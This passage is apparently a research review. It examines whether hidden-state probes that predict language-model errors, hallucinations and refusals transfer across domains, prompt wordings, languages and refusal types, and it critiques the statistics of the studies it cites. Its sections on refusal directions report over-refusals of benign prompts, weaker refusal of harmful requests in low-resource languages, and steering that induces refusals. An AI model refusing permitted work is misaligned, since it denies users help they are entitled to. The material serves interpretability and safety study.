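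A cue that predicts errors on one task can transfer to another if it marks difficulty in both. Ji and colleagues measured how strongly each word in a query affected their predictor's output, and found the largest effects from unfamiliar names and other key terms, such as "amniotes" in a question about when early amniotes split into two groups. Rare names may help predict errors across most factual questions, but not on a word problem about the price of pencils, where every word is familiar.

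There is evidence that cues of this sort inflate published scores. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined leading detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote with the help of retrieved documents. A spurious correlation in the data accounted for much of the detectors' performance. Once the researchers controlled for it, the leading methods did no better than supervised linear probes, and every method performed close to chance on data unlike the training set. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also found that existing detectors worked well within a domain but poorly across domains. Both studies concern hallucinations in text the model has already written. They make the mechanism more credible, but a probe on the prompt-final state uses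 different information and might rely on different cues.

### Hallucination neurons in six domains

The largest recent test of the specific view, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used individual neurons as predictors. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network of thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active it is. The researchers measured how much every neuron contributed while the model processed the tokens of its answer, then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was false. An L1 penalty set most of the regression's weights to exactly zero. Usually fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a non-zero weight, and the researchers called these hallucination neurons, or H-neurons.

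The H-neurons paper reports strong generalisation from a predictor trained only on trivia. For Mistral 7B, accuracy was 78.4% on trivia, 71.5% on questions that people had typed into Google, 75.5% on biomedical questions and 91.1% on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. But the same number of randomly chosen neurons gave 80.9% on the invented things, so using H-neurons added only about 10 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the H-neurons gave 43.1% on the invented things, below the 50.6% for random neurons. All four sets consist of short factual questions, so they test transfer between subjects but hardly test transfer between formats.

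Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, varied both. They took 1,000 items from each of six domains:

- trivia questions with free-form answers;
- legal cases, where the model picks the correct holding from five options;
- financial texts, which it sorts into three kinds of sentiment;
- school science questions with four options;
- everyday moral judgements with two possible answers;
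- pieces of code that do or don't contain a security flaw.

The five models were Qwen2.5-3B, Nemotron-Mini-4B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model and domain, Vaddi and Vaddi recorded the activity of every feed-forward neuron, multiplied by the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state. They labelled each item by whether the model's answer was wrong, and fitted an L1-penalised classifier, tuning the penalty on the same domain. They then tested every classifier on every domain. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models.

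| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

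The mean score is 0.783 when the classifier is tested on the domain it was trained on and 0.563 when it is tested on another. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28% of the classifier's discriminative power, but they measure from zero. Measured from 0.5, the classifier keeps only 22% of its discriminative power. The gap appears in every model, ranging from 0.160 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. Including the code domain slightly exaggerates the failure, because code errors were hard to predict even with training on code. Without code, the means are 0.82 and 0.59, which is still a large drop.

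Law and science are the exception. The legal classifier scored 0.698 on science and the science classifier 0.722 on law. In Mistral 7B the scores were 0.873 and 0.845, close to those within each domain, though they come from only 76 science and 82 legal test items. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both domains depend on structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers may share a cue about multiple choice, since law and science are the only domains in which the model chooses from a list of several written options. A shared format doesn't always lead to transfer, since morals and code both have two possible answers and show almost none, but the code classifier had very little signal to transfer.

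The study doesn't test pre-generation predictors. Its procedure appears to read answer tokens, because the neuron measurements were identical whenever two different prompts led a model to the same answers. Reading answer tokens matters more in classification tasks than in trivia. If a model calls too many actions immoral, its "immoral" answers are wrong more often than its "moral" ones, so a classifier can predict errors fairly well just by detecting which word the model chose. That cue doesn't help in any other domain. The model's state at the end of the prompt may also contain some information about the coming word, but a classifier can exploit the bias more easily when it sees the word itself. Failed transfer at answer tokens could therefore make the earlier signals look more specific than they are.

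The lists of selected neurons don't support Vaddi and Vaddi's further conclusion that each domain has its own population of hallucination neurons, because the lists are unstable even within a domain. When the researchers refitted a classifier with another random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected by either fit were selected by both. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found a likely reason. Of 22 neurons that the method selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron it did not select. An L1 penalty tends to keep one member of such a correlated group more or less arbitrarily.

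Choosing between correlated neurons may also hurt transfer. Two neurons might rise and fall together on trivia but separately on legal questions, so a classifier that picks the wrong one could stay accurate on trivia and do much worse on legal questions. A probe that spreads its weight over the whole hidden state might transfer better. The neuron results are good evidence that this kind of classifier is specific to its domain, but weaker evidence about the difference-of-means directions used for forecasting.

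Cavus and colleagues also tested transfer between trivia, biomedical questions and Google queries, and their classifier scored above chance in all six combinations. Their labels again came from the model's own answers, and the classifier used separate measurements for the answer tokens and the remaining tokens. They made the task easier by keeping only questions that the model got right on all ten attempts or wrong on all ten. The result still agrees with Gao and colleagues and with the clusters that Orgad and colleagues found. Predictors seem to perform much better on a new subject than on a new kind of task.

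### Changing only the instruction

A probe may fail even when the task stays the same. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave four Llama and Gemma models statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the final token of the prompt to tell true statements from false ones. A pre-generation predictor reads the same token, but the label here is the truth of a sentence that somebody else wrote, which has no connection with whether the model is about to make a mistake.

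The researchers compared prompts containing only a statement with prompts that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts in Llama 3.1 8B, the directions learned from the two kinds of prompt were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy when the instruction was added, sharply at some layers for simple facts and less severely for arithmetic. The results were consistent when both prompts ended with a full stop, which suggests that the change wasn't due to one prompt ending in a colon and the other in a full stop.

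The instruction did improve how well probes transferred between tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, transferred weakly to simple facts when the model saw bare statements, but its mean AUROC on those facts was 0.96 with an instruction. Directions learned under differently worded instructions were also closely aligned. The important difference may be whether the model is judging the statement or just reading it. If so, probes from two ordinary question-answering prompts might be more closely aligned than the near-perpendicular result suggests.

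Instructions did not remove the limits on transfer to harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues had the models judge claims about how many cities in a list belong to a given country. With two cities, a model can check whether both are in the country, but a list of five requires counting. A probe trained on the short lists scored 0.57 on the longer ones, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists.

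In the same study, a probe trained at layers 4 to 10 on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly, but it ranked negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards. It had probably learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, a surface cue that goes with truth only when the sentence lacks a "not". From the middle layers onwards, the same training data produced a direction that handled both kinds of statement. Whether a probe is specific to its dataset therefore depends partly on the layer, and its score on that dataset does not show which layer will generalise.

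These results show that an instruction can change the model's state at the end of the prompt enough that a probe stops working. By analogy, a correctness predictor needs to be retested whenever the system prompt changes. Some prompt changes are evidently harmless, since the trivia direction worked on arithmetic even though the prompt contained different worked examples.

### Transfer between English and Arabic

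*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found large differences between models in how well a hallucination detector transferred. If every probe learned only the quirks of its own dataset, transfer should fail in much the same way in every model. The paper tested six models that handle both English and Arabic, using TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic question set. GPT-4o judged whether each model's own answer was a hallucination. The detector was a small neural network whose inputs were averaged over all the generated tokens. They measured how much the hidden states and attention patterns changed from layer to layer, and the probabilities the model gave to tokens as it wrote.

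The table shows AUROC on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA for detectors trained on each of the three sets.

| Model | Trained on Arabic TruthfulQA | Trained on English TruthfulQA | Trained on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
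| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English worked as well on Arabic as one trained in Arabic, but for ALLaM and SILMA, two models built mainly for Arabic, the English-trained detector was useless. Transfer was not always symmetrical. Aya's English-trained detector did well on Arabic, but its Arabic-trained detector scored only 0.57 on English, compared with 0.83 for the English-trained one.

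Rescaling helped produce the successful transfers between languages. Arabic answers had systematically lower token probabilities, so the researchers rescaled the features of the training and test sets separately. This removes one of the usual obstacles to transfer. It requires no labels from the new language, but it does require a batch of examples.

Some of the gains on HalluScore are also uncertain. For Phi-4-mini, the detector trained on Arabic TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.72 on HalluScore, against 0.57 for one trained on HalluScore itself. But the reported F1 scores imply that only about 9 of the model's 206 test answers were correct, which is too few to estimate AUROC precisely.

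None of the features is available at the end of the prompt, so the study can't show that a forecast would transfer across languages in the same models. SILMA's detector transferred well from HalluScore to Arabic TruthfulQA, which has different questions, but failed completely between the English and Arabic versions of the same questions. The study counts against the strictest form of the specific view, in which every dataset has its own signal. It also complicates the idea that probes fail because different things make the new questions hard.

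## Whether one "about to refuse" direction covers different kinds of refusal

The most detailed evidence for the third view, in which a shared core combines with type-specific parts, comes from refusals. Knowledge refusals and safety refusals can look almost identical, and Son and colleagues tested whether the model's hidden states just before them are also similar.

### Sets of four matched prompts

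Each of the study's 213 sets contains four prompts on the same topic with nearly the same wording. In the example used to guide the writing of these sets, one prompt asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, which doesn't exist, and another asks for a named neighbour's number, which is private. The two controls ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the apartment building's management office. Knowledge refusals in this study are therefore mostly responses to questions about invented things, unlike the "I don't know" answers to trivia that scored low on the correctness direction.

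GPT-4o-mini drafted 600 pairs of refusal prompts in 20 categories, such as personal data, forged documents and medical or legal advice. Fixed rules and a GPT-5 judge cut these to 384 pairs, and checks on the controls left 269 full sets. The researchers then dropped 56 sets on which at least one of the six models did not behave as intended, leaving 213. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that the researchers had trained further, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals.

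### Two directions and their common part

For each layer, Son and colleagues took the prompt-final state for every refusal prompt, subtracted the state for its control, and averaged over the sets:

d_K = mean of [h(knowledge refusal) − h(its control)]

d_S = mean of [h(safety refusal) − h(its control)]

The cosine similarity between d_K and d_S peaked between a quarter and halfway through the network, at 0.70 to 0.79 in the six models. It was 0.78 and 0.72 in two newer models. In one of these, it was 0.76 on 125 new sets based on XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them.

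The researchers then split each direction into a common part, along the line halfway between the two, and a specific part perpendicular to it. With both directions scaled to length 1, the common part has a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths give no information beyond the cosine between the directions, because they always equal cos(θ/2) and sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the directions (here 37° to 46°). The common part is also the same length for both directions by construction, so the split can't show that one kind of refusal depends more on it than the other does.

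Probes on the model's state at the end of the prompt provide separate evidence that knowledge refusals and safety refusals share a signal. A probe trained to distinguish the pooled refusal prompts from the pooled controls had an AUROC about 0.45 higher than the same probe with shuffled labels. A probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of refusal from each other had an AUROC only about 0.11 higher than with shuffled labels.

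It is less clear that the common signal is about refusing. Son and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to prefer public institutions and official contacts when writing either kind of control. In the phone-number example, both refusal prompts name an individual and both controls name an office, so the common direction could partly represent that difference. They checked for shared wording and found that the two controls in a set resembled each other more than the two refusal prompts did. But that comparison doesn't test for other differences between refusal prompts and their controls.

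### Why transfer is unequal

Despite the high cosine, the probes transferred much better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than in the other direction. Logistic-regression probes trained on safety refusals had an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86 on knowledge refusals, while those trained on knowledge refusals had an accuracy of 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals. The safety probes kept 66% to 80% of the advantage over guessing that a probe trained on the target kind had, and the knowledge probes kept 24% to 39%. The gap was about as large in the newer models, on the XSTest-based sets, and when the extra training came in the opposite order.

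The cosine between the two probe directions is the same whichever way a probe is transferred, so it can't by itself explain why transfer works better from safety to knowledge refusals than in reverse. Part of the reason is that knowledge refusals are easier to tell from their controls, so a probe can be further from the best direction and still classify them accurately. If each class's activations were spread equally in all directions and the thresholds were well placed, Llama 3 8B's cosine of 0.79 and the probes' accuracy within each kind of refusal would predict transfer accuracies of 0.90 from safety to knowledge and 0.76 in reverse. That difference is about half of the observed gap.

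The rest may arise because logistic regression avoids noisy coordinates instead of following the mean difference. In Kazei's comparison of refusals and wrong answers, 96% of the length of the mean difference lay in the plane where the states varied most, compared with 47% of the length of the probe's direction.

A small example shows how this could produce unequal transfer. Suppose the control has a mean hidden state of zero, and any refusal shifts the state by 2 along a shared coordinate with a standard deviation of 1. A knowledge refusal also shifts it by 1.5 along a second coordinate, perhaps one for unfamiliar names, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean differences from the control are then (2, 1.5) for knowledge refusals and (2, 0) for safety refusals, and their cosine is 0.8. The table compares the accuracy of the best linear probes in this example with the results for Llama 3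 8B.

| Trained on | Tested on | Example | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Safety | Safety | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Safety | Knowledge | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Knowledge | Safety | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The safety probe can use only the shared coordinate, which works equally well for knowledge refusals. The knowledge probe gives the second coordinate three times as much weight as the shared one because the second is less noisy. Safety refusals don't move along the second coordinate, so only 24% of them score above the knowledge probe's threshold.

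The example shows that two well-aligned directions can produce very unequal transfer. The close match is not evidence that Llama works this way, since the example's numbers could have been chosen differently. The example also suggests that the threshold may cause much of the poor transfer, because the knowledge probe still has an AUROC of 0.78 on safety refusals. Son and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy, so their results may overstate how much of the ranking is lost.

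### Commit, then specify

To explain their results, Son and colleagues propose what they call commit-then-specify. A model first commits to refusing through the shared component, and its later layers then add the reason, either a lack of knowledge or a rule. They suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared component, perhaps because safety training reinforces a general policy of declining.

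To see where the grounds for refusal appear, the researchers projected d_K and d_S at every layer onto the part of the final-layer knowledge direction that is specific to knowledge refusals. Both projections stayed near zero for most of the network and moved apart only in the last layers. The researchers also passed the final-layer directions through the step that scores the next word. The common direction gave higher scores to "sorry" and "regret" than to "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two kinds of refusal linked words such as "based" and "presently" with knowledge refusals, and "illegal" and "privacy" with safety refusals.

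The late separation is weaker evidence than it looks. The projections depend on the lengths of d_K and d_S, and hidden states usually get longer towards the end of a network, so a difference present throughout the network could become visible only in the late layers. The last layers also prepare the first word of the reply, and the two kinds of refusal may begin with different words. The transfer gap was already present in early layers, which suggests that those layers carry some information specific to the type of refusal.

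A refusal may not be fixed by the end of the prompt either. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) tested this in a multilingual model by adding the direction for harmful requests to its hidden states at layer 10. In a single pass, this made refusal words more likely, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Adding the direction again for every generated token did make the model refuse. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt might therefore detect the reason for a refusal before the refusal itself is fixed.

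### Eleven categories of refusal

Arditi and colleagues (2024) argued that a single direction in hidden-state space controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions from eleven categories of prompt across four benchmarks. The categories included several kinds of harmful request, tasks the model cannot do (such as transcribing audio), questions that treat it as a person, and requests with missing information.

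Each category's direction is the mean hidden state over 32 prompts that call for a refusal minus the mean over 32 benign prompts. The table shows some of the cosines for Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, measured at the second-to-last token of the prompt.

| | Crime | Hate speech | Unsupported task | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Crime | | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
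| Hate speech | | | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Unsupported task | | | | 0.63 |

Directions from repeated samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories. The categories formed two clusters, one for safety and content rules and the other for tasks that the model can't do or that are too unclear to attempt. Each category covered many subjects, so topic alone probably didn't produce the clusters.

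The middling cosines are poor evidence for a shared core, because nearly all the directions were computed by subtracting the mean of the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the two kinds of prompt that call for a refusal, crime prompts and unsupported tasks, had nothing in common, and their means were as far from each other as from the benign mean. The three means would form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions from the benign mean would be 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5, close to the 0.48 in the table. Son and colleagues used separate controls for each kind of refusal, so their cosines don't have this problem.

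The source of the prompts also affects the directions. The general safety direction comes from WildGuardMix, which also supplied the benign prompts, while most of the other directions compare prompts from two different datasets. The direction for the safety prompts in CoCoNot, another benchmark, was closer to the direction for CoCoNot's questions with no definite answer (0.72) than to the WildGuardMix safety direction (0.66). This is hard to explain if the directions reflect only the kind of refusal.

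Joad and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the categories share a core, partly from an analysis with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features, here out of 16,384. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active before refusals of harmful prompts than before answers to benign ones. They report that about 880 of the top 1,000 features were the same in all eleven categories. That figure can't be right, because any feature common to all eleven is also shared by every pair, and their own tables show pairs that share as few as 731. Even 731 is a large overlap, but a list of 1,000 may contain many features that barely distinguish refusals from answers.

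### When the prompt and the behaviour disagree

Son and colleagues kept only sets on which every model behaved as intended, so a probe that just detected invented names or sensitive targets could score as well as one that detected a coming refusal. Distinguishing the two requires harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

In an appendix, Joad and colleagues computed two directions in Gemma 2 9B, again at the second-last prompt token. One runs from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmful prompts that it refused, and the other from benign prompts that it answered to benign prompts that it refused. Each direction therefore reflects a difference in behaviour on the same kind of prompt, and the two share no group of prompts. If the model had a single "about to refuse" direction, they should be closely aligned. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.28,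 with a standard deviation of 0.13 across samples.

That is well above what random directions would give, but it corresponds to an angle of 74°. Even this modest overlap could arise simply because both directions partly reflect how harmful a prompt appears, rather than refusal itself. Harmful prompts that get an answer are probably less blatant than those that don't, and benign prompts that get a refusal probably look more suspicious than those that get an answer.

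The standard refusal direction, which runs from answered benign prompts to refused harmful ones, was even further from the direction for over-refusals (mistaken refusals of benign prompts). The mean cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.10, even though both start from answered benign prompts. Joad and colleagues take this to mean that the standard direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts. If so, a predictor trained on that contrast may miss many over-refusals.

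Over-refusals don't seem to share a stable direction even with each other. A direction built from 23 XSTest over-refusals had a cosine of about 0.15 with over-refusal directions from a much larger pool, compared with about 0.53 for the standard refusal direction. These figures are rough because there were only 23 prompts, but Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found a similar pattern in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating an alarming question or judging its sentiment, and had GPT-4o classify the replies as answers or refusals. They took hidden states at the "final token" but didn't make clear whether this was the last token of the prompt or of the reply.

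At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. Both directions start from answered benign prompts, so this cosine, too, is no higher than the triangle example would produce. The over-refusal directions also varied by task. In the middle layers, the hidden states grouped mainly by task, and within each task the refused and answered prompts lay close together. A probe trained on mistaken refusals of translation requests might therefore fail on sentiment questions, though comparing directions isn't enough to show that it would.

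Maskey and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests. The probes were almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. Maskey and colleagues caution that this accuracy may only reflect differences in wording, because the two groups of prompts came from different datasets.

### Refusals in other languages

A change of language can also weaken the link between whether a prompt is harmful and whether the model refuses it. In a study of 23 languages by Aziz and colleagues (2026), a direction from languages with plentiful training data separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in low-resource languages as in English, yet the refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, summarise this result and argue that the comparison was too easy. But if the direction does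 detect harmfulness in low-resource languages, using it to predict refusals there would produce many false alarms.

Balani and Panda trained logistic-regression probes on Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden states at the end of English prompts, then tested the probes in nine other languages. The labels mark whether a prompt is harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses it. In the easy condition, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions unrelated to the harmful ones. The hard condition used prompts from XSTest, where the safe prompts resemble the unsafe ones. The table shows AUROC for English and five of the other languages.

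| Language | Easy comparison | Hard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The pattern was similar in a second model, Aya Expanse 8B. Translation quality doesn't fully explain the pattern. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations scored about equally well on an automatic check, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The transfer scores may even be too high, because the foreign-language test items were translations of prompts used to train the probe.

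Directions computed separately in each language are much less similar than these scores suggest. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili by subtracting the mean final-token state over safe prompts from the mean over harmful ones. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5 models, the African-language directions mostly had cosines between −0.15 and 0.15 with the English one, except for Swahili in Llama, at 0.46. For Amharic in Qwen 2.5, the cosine was −0.04 with literal translations, although Balani and Panda's English-trained probe reached 0.977 on Amharic in their easy comparison. The two studies used different prompts and layers, so their results don't contradict each other, and as with the trivia and arithmetic directions, a near-zero cosine doesn't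 rule out transfer.

How similar refusal directions look across languages can depend as much on the layer as on the language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, computed a refusal direction for each language in Qwen 2.5 14B from the fourth-last token of the prompt. At layer 30, the Belarusian direction aligned closely with the English one, but the Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity with it of about −0.01. Bashkir's alignment with English peaked around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's around layers 20 to 25.

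The Bashkir and Tajik directions probably don't represent refusal. In Ivanova's tests, the model refused about 95% of harmful requests in English but only 12% in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik. Each direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, and in those two languages the model would answer most prompts of both kinds.

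## Whether a transferring probe reads the model or only the question

A probe can transfer by detecting cues in the question, such as an obscure name, that signal difficulty for almost every language model. Or it may detect whether this particular model has the fact it needs or is about to decline. If it detects only cues in the question, a small text classifier could do the same job without access to the hidden states, and neither could predict which of two models will fail on a given question.

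A model computes its hidden states from both the question and its weights, so it is hard to tell whether a probe reads the model or only the question. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require what they call privileged access, meaning that the labels must depend on something in the hidden states that nobody could recover from the input alone. They found that some well-known evidence of self-knowledge fails this condition. In one earlier experiment, prompts contradicted a fact the model knew, for instance by presenting Rome instead of Paris as the capital of France. Gemma 3 27B then had to predict labels, computed from its hidden states, for how strongly it held each belief. It was right 42% to 48% of the time, while linear classifiers that saw only the input vectors for two of the names, before any layer had processed them, were right 48% to 57% of the time. That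 experiment tested a model's predictions about itself, but an outside probe needs the same kind of control.

### Old questions that the model cannot answer

Many question sets combine easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. On such a set, a probe can predict errors fairly well by detecting dates like 2025. Kazei built ConfabQA, the set of 784 questions behind the refusal results above, to remove this shortcut. It includes 153 obscure questions about events before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). The answers to these questions were probably in Qwen3-1.7B's training data, but the model got only 33% of them right. It got 62% of the well-known questions right and 20% of those about events after the cutoff.

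Kazei compared every probe with four baselines that use no hidden states. The first counts the words and word pairs in the question. The second uses simple features such as the question's length, its capitalised words and any year it mentions. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds the category (well-known, obscure or after the cutoff), which is in effect a human estimate of difficulty. The table shows how accurately the probe and the best baseline predicted correct answers on all 784 questions.

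| Model | Always guess "wrong" | Best baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68.1% | 88.0% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.4% | 91.8% | 94.3% |

Llama's probe reached 94.3% accuracy, only 2.4 points more than was possible without the hidden state, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. On the obscure questions alone, Qwen's probe did 2.5 points worse than the best baseline, although 153 questions are too few to rule out a small advantage for the probe.

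### Llama's larger margin on trivia

The results were very different on PopQA and TriviaQA. Kazei drew 30 random subsamples from each dataset, with equal numbers of successes and failures, and averaged the probe's margin over the best text baseline. The table gives that margin in percentage points, first with refusals counted as failures and then with refusals excluded. The last two columns show the accuracies used to calculate the second margin.

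| Questions and model | Margin with refusals | Margin without refusals | Probe without refusals | Best text baseline without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 20.8 | 82.4% | 61.6% |
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 3.3 | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.3 | 17.7 | 74.2% | 56.5% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 9.6 | 9.4 | 69.4% | 60.0% |

These margins are too large to come from choosing the best layer. When Kazei shuffled the labels in a related check, the margin averaged 0.6 points and rarely exceeded 1.3. The larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of 5.8 points on PopQA, close to that of the smaller Qwen model.

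Llama's weaker text baseline seems to explain most of the gap between the models on PopQA, although Kazei argues that the baseline doesn't explain the gap and concludes that Llama's hidden states hold much more information about correctness. Without refusals, the two probes are nearly equally accurate, at 82.4% and 79.2%. About four-fifths of the difference in margin comes from the text baseline, which predicts Qwen's successes much better than Llama's. Qwen's successes may depend more on the kind of fact a question asks for, which the wording reveals. On TriviaQA, the baseline accounts for slightly less than half of the difference. So Llama's successes are harder to predict from the wording, but there is less evidence that its hidden states hold more information than Qwen's.

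The text baselines also can't easily distinguish a famous person from an obscure one. The word-count classifier ignores any word or phrase that appears in only one training question, which must exclude most of the names in PopQA, and the other features available for PopQA are ones such as length and punctuation. Any language model's hidden state probably contains that information, so part of Llama's margin could come from the subject's fame instead of anything specific to Llama.

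A probe's margin over a text-only baseline depends heavily on how strong the baseline is. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer had an AUROC of 0.758. It beat a classifier using surface features by 0.243 and a word-count classifier by 0.118, but it did not clearly beat a language model fine-tuned to read the same text.

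### What survived transfer

Kazei obtained the retention figures given earlier for these models by training a correctness probe on each of the three question sets and applying it unchanged to the other two. These figures are based on margins over the majority rule for the test set, so those margins are not comparable with the margins over text.

| Model | Average margin within a dataset | Average margin after transfer | Retention | Transfers that beat the majority rule |
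|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | −54% | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | −14% | 3 of 6 |

Gemma's average combines four transfers to ConfabQA and TriviaQA, which beat the majority rule by a mean of 8.3 points, with two to PopQA, which fell far below it. The probe trained on ConfabQA was right on 38.3% of PopQA questions, whereas always predicting failure would have been right on 80.2%.

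An accuracy that low implies that the probe predicted success for at least half of the questions Gemma failed, as it would with a misplaced threshold. Kazei froze both the threshold and the averages used to rescale each coordinate, so any general shift in the hidden states between datasets directly changed the scores. Under the equal-spread model, even a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would also be right only 38% of the time on PopQA if its threshold lay 0.7 standard deviations below the average score for failures. The probe's ranking of Gemma's questions may therefore have transferred much better than −54% suggests.

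Llama's 81%, by contrast, may be partly due to an easy test set. Llama answered 80.7% of ConfabQA's older questions correctly and 0.2% of those about events after the cutoff. A rule that predicts success for every older question and failure for every later one would be right 92.6% of the time. The probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA reached 94.0% and 93.8% on ConfabQA, so they may have done little more than detect that the later questions were about unfamiliar things. Without ConfabQA, Llama's retention falls to about 65%. That is still far better than Qwen's, but comparing the probes with the majority rule can't show whether a text classifier would have transferred equally well.

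### Refusals as part of the signal

When Kazei dropped the refusals, Llama's correctness probe kept about 83% of its margin over the text baseline on both PopQA and TriviaQA. The probe therefore separates right from wrong answers when Llama attempts one. The percentage is approximate because the two margins it compares come from different ways of marking the answers.

But Kazei ran this check within each dataset, so it doesn't show how much of the transfer came from refusals. At least 87% of Llama's failures on ConfabQA were refusals, so a probe that detected only refusals could have reached about 91% accuracy there.

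Kazei also trained probes to predict refusals directly. For Llama, the probes beat the best text baseline by 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA. Qwen refused too rarely on these datasets for a reliable estimate, but it refused 147 times on ConfabQA, always on questions about events after the cutoff. Among the post-cutoff questions that Qwen either refused or answered wrongly, a probe separated the two groups 9.6 points better than the best baseline, so it wasn't just detecting a recent date.

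There is reason to expect a stronger signal for refusals than for correctness, because the model itself produces the refusal and its final hidden state must contain whatever leads to the first word. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether its answer is correct. Kazei's direction for Qwen refusals fits this account. When Kazei passed it through the step that scores the next word, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff".

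Changing the hidden state supported the same interpretation. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and added the refusal direction once, at the last prompt token, scaled to about 0.9 times the state's length. The share of replies that opened like a refusal rose from 10% to 97%, but only 30% became actual refusals, and in the rest Qwen went on to answer. Adding the correctness direction in the same way had no comparable effect. So the refusal probe detects something that affects Qwen's behaviour, at least its opening words, while the correctness probe may not.

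### The post-training explanation

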